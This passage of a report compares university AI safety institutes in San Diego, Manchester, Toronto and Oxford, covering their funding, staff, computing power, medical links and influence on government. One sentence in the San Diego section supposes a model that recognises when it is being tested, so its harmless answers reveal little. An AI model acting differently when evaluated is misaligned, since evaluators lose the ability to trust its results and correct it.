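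Mikhail Belkin, a data scientist, and Eddy Keming Chen, who works in philosophy and data science, lead one of its two initiatives. One of their questions is how to judge whether a system does what people intend when it outperforms its evaluators at the task. This is partly a question about evidence, a subject philosophers of science know well. For example, an evaluator would learn little from a thousand harmless answers if the model could recognise that it was being tested.

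Four researchers from data science and computer science lead the other initiative, on testing agents. They plan to build an open-source testbed, which will let other laboratories check their methods. None of the four comes from the humanities. If the philosophers only comment on the tests afterwards, they may have as little influence as the ethicists of the Human Genome Project had.

Adding arts and humanities is different from adding social science. A philosopher can explain what meaningful human oversight would require, but finding out whether a tired office worker reads an AI agent's plan before approving it requires an experiment. The university's psychologists and cognitive scientists, who could run one, belong to a school that is not one of the two partners.

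The centre starts with $1 million over three years, plus $250,000 in shared computing. The UK institute spends $1 million in about four days. The centre's money could pay three or four junior researchers, so the centre will need grants soon to do more than bring existing staff together.

### A security agency and the Manchester universities

Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, chose universities in Greater Manchester for a new centre in 2026. The centre's subject is how people and AI can work together in ordinary jobs and in national security, according to the University of Manchester's *GCHQ and Greater Manchester universities launch major new human-AI research centre*. For instance, an intelligence analyst might trust an AI summary too much after a month without errors.

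The University of Manchester said that in an earlier partnership with the area's universities, GCHQ chose them because they were nearby, not for a particular discipline. When a government chooses a department, it usually also chooses a method, so choosing a city first leaves more room for social scientists.

The University of Manchester's *Research Fellowship in Human AI-Teaming* (2026), a job advert from August, gives an idea of the likely terms. It does not name the new centre, but it offers up to three fellowships on the same subject at the University of Manchester, Manchester Metropolitan University and the University of Salford. Manchester's social science school placed the advert, which was open to applicants from behavioural science, AI or both. Each fellow gets one mentor at a university and another in government.

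The fellows will have less freedom than other academics. They must revise their proposals with officials to fit the government's priorities and get the government sponsor's approval before publishing in journals. Some of their work may be classified. They also need a high-level security clearance, which restricts travel to certain countries, and the university may end a fellowship if the fellow loses the clearance.

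The fellowships pay between £37,694 and £46,049 a year, well below the starting salary of about £65,000 for the UK institute's technical posts in 2025. They run until March 2028, with a possible extension. A fellow who started in October 2026 would have about 18 months, and vetting could use up some of that time. A young psychologist who spent half of the fellowship on classified work might have only one or two papers to show a future employer.

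### The missing medical schools

Medical schools play little visible part in these institutes. UC San Diego's medical school is not a partner in the new centre. The Manchester advert is for behavioural scientists and AI researchers, not doctors. In Toronto the connection is mostly through individuals. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Speakers 2024* (2024) includes Daniel Buchman, a bioethicist at the university's school of public health and a mental-health hospital, who spoke at the institute's annual conference. Such contact is useful but much more limited than running a clinical trial together. The institute originally expected to add powerful biotechnologies to its work in its second five years, which might have brought in more medical researchers, but both of its current chairs work on AI safety.

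FHI probably did the most medical work of the four, although it belonged to a philosophy faculty. Its biosafety team included people trained as doctors and worked on practical medical questions during the pandemic. From 2018 FHI also gave scholarships to doctoral students across Oxford, including some in clinical medicine. They took their degrees in their own departments, so FHI could support a medical researcher without asking the philosophers to appoint one. Other institutes could easily do the same, since a scholarship for a trainee psychiatrist who wants to study chatbots would cost much less than a chair in medicine.

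### Models, computing power and a way to be heard

University researchers, like most others outside the state institutes, seldom get to examine a company's new model before its release. Toronto partly gets around this through its two AI safety professors. Roger Grosse also works on Anthropic's alignment team, and David Duvenaud recently spent a long sabbatical there. They can learn how a company tests its models, but they presumably can't share confidential results with colleagues in Toronto, and they may find it awkward to criticise Anthropic in public. The Schwartz Reisman Institute named a Google vice president and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark to its first advisory board, so critics could reasonably question the institute's independence in a dispute with either company.

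Computing power is even scarcer. If an advanced chip costs $2.50 an hour to rent, San Diego's $250,000 would rent about four for three years. That is enough to test small models and run modest experiments, but AI companies train their largest models on many thousands of chips. Jakob Foerster, who will lead a new publicly funded AI laboratory at Oxford, told UKRI, Britain's research funding agency, that the country could not win by outspending the biggest technology companies on data and computing. He wants to find more efficient methods instead. That approach is sensible for research on new kinds of AI, but it doesn't help an evaluator who needs to run a very large model thousands of times.

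University researchers also need people in government to listen to them. FHI did well at this for an institute with no official role. Its staff briefed Parliament, some junior researchers spent time on loan to government, and in a 2021 speech at the United Nations the prime minister quoted a book by Toby Ord, one of its philosophers. Jade Leung, who later became the UK institute's chief technology officer, had worked on FHI's AI governance team. In Canada, Lie and Duvenaud sit on the industry ministry's advisory group on safe AI, and a third Toronto professor, Sheila McIlraith, is on the research council of the Canadian AI Safety Institute.

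University institutes' connections to government depend on invitations. A minister can ignore an Oxford report for a year without explaining why, while a state institute can usually get its findings to the right official within days. The Manchester fellows should have a reader in government from the start, but that reader can also stop them from publishing.
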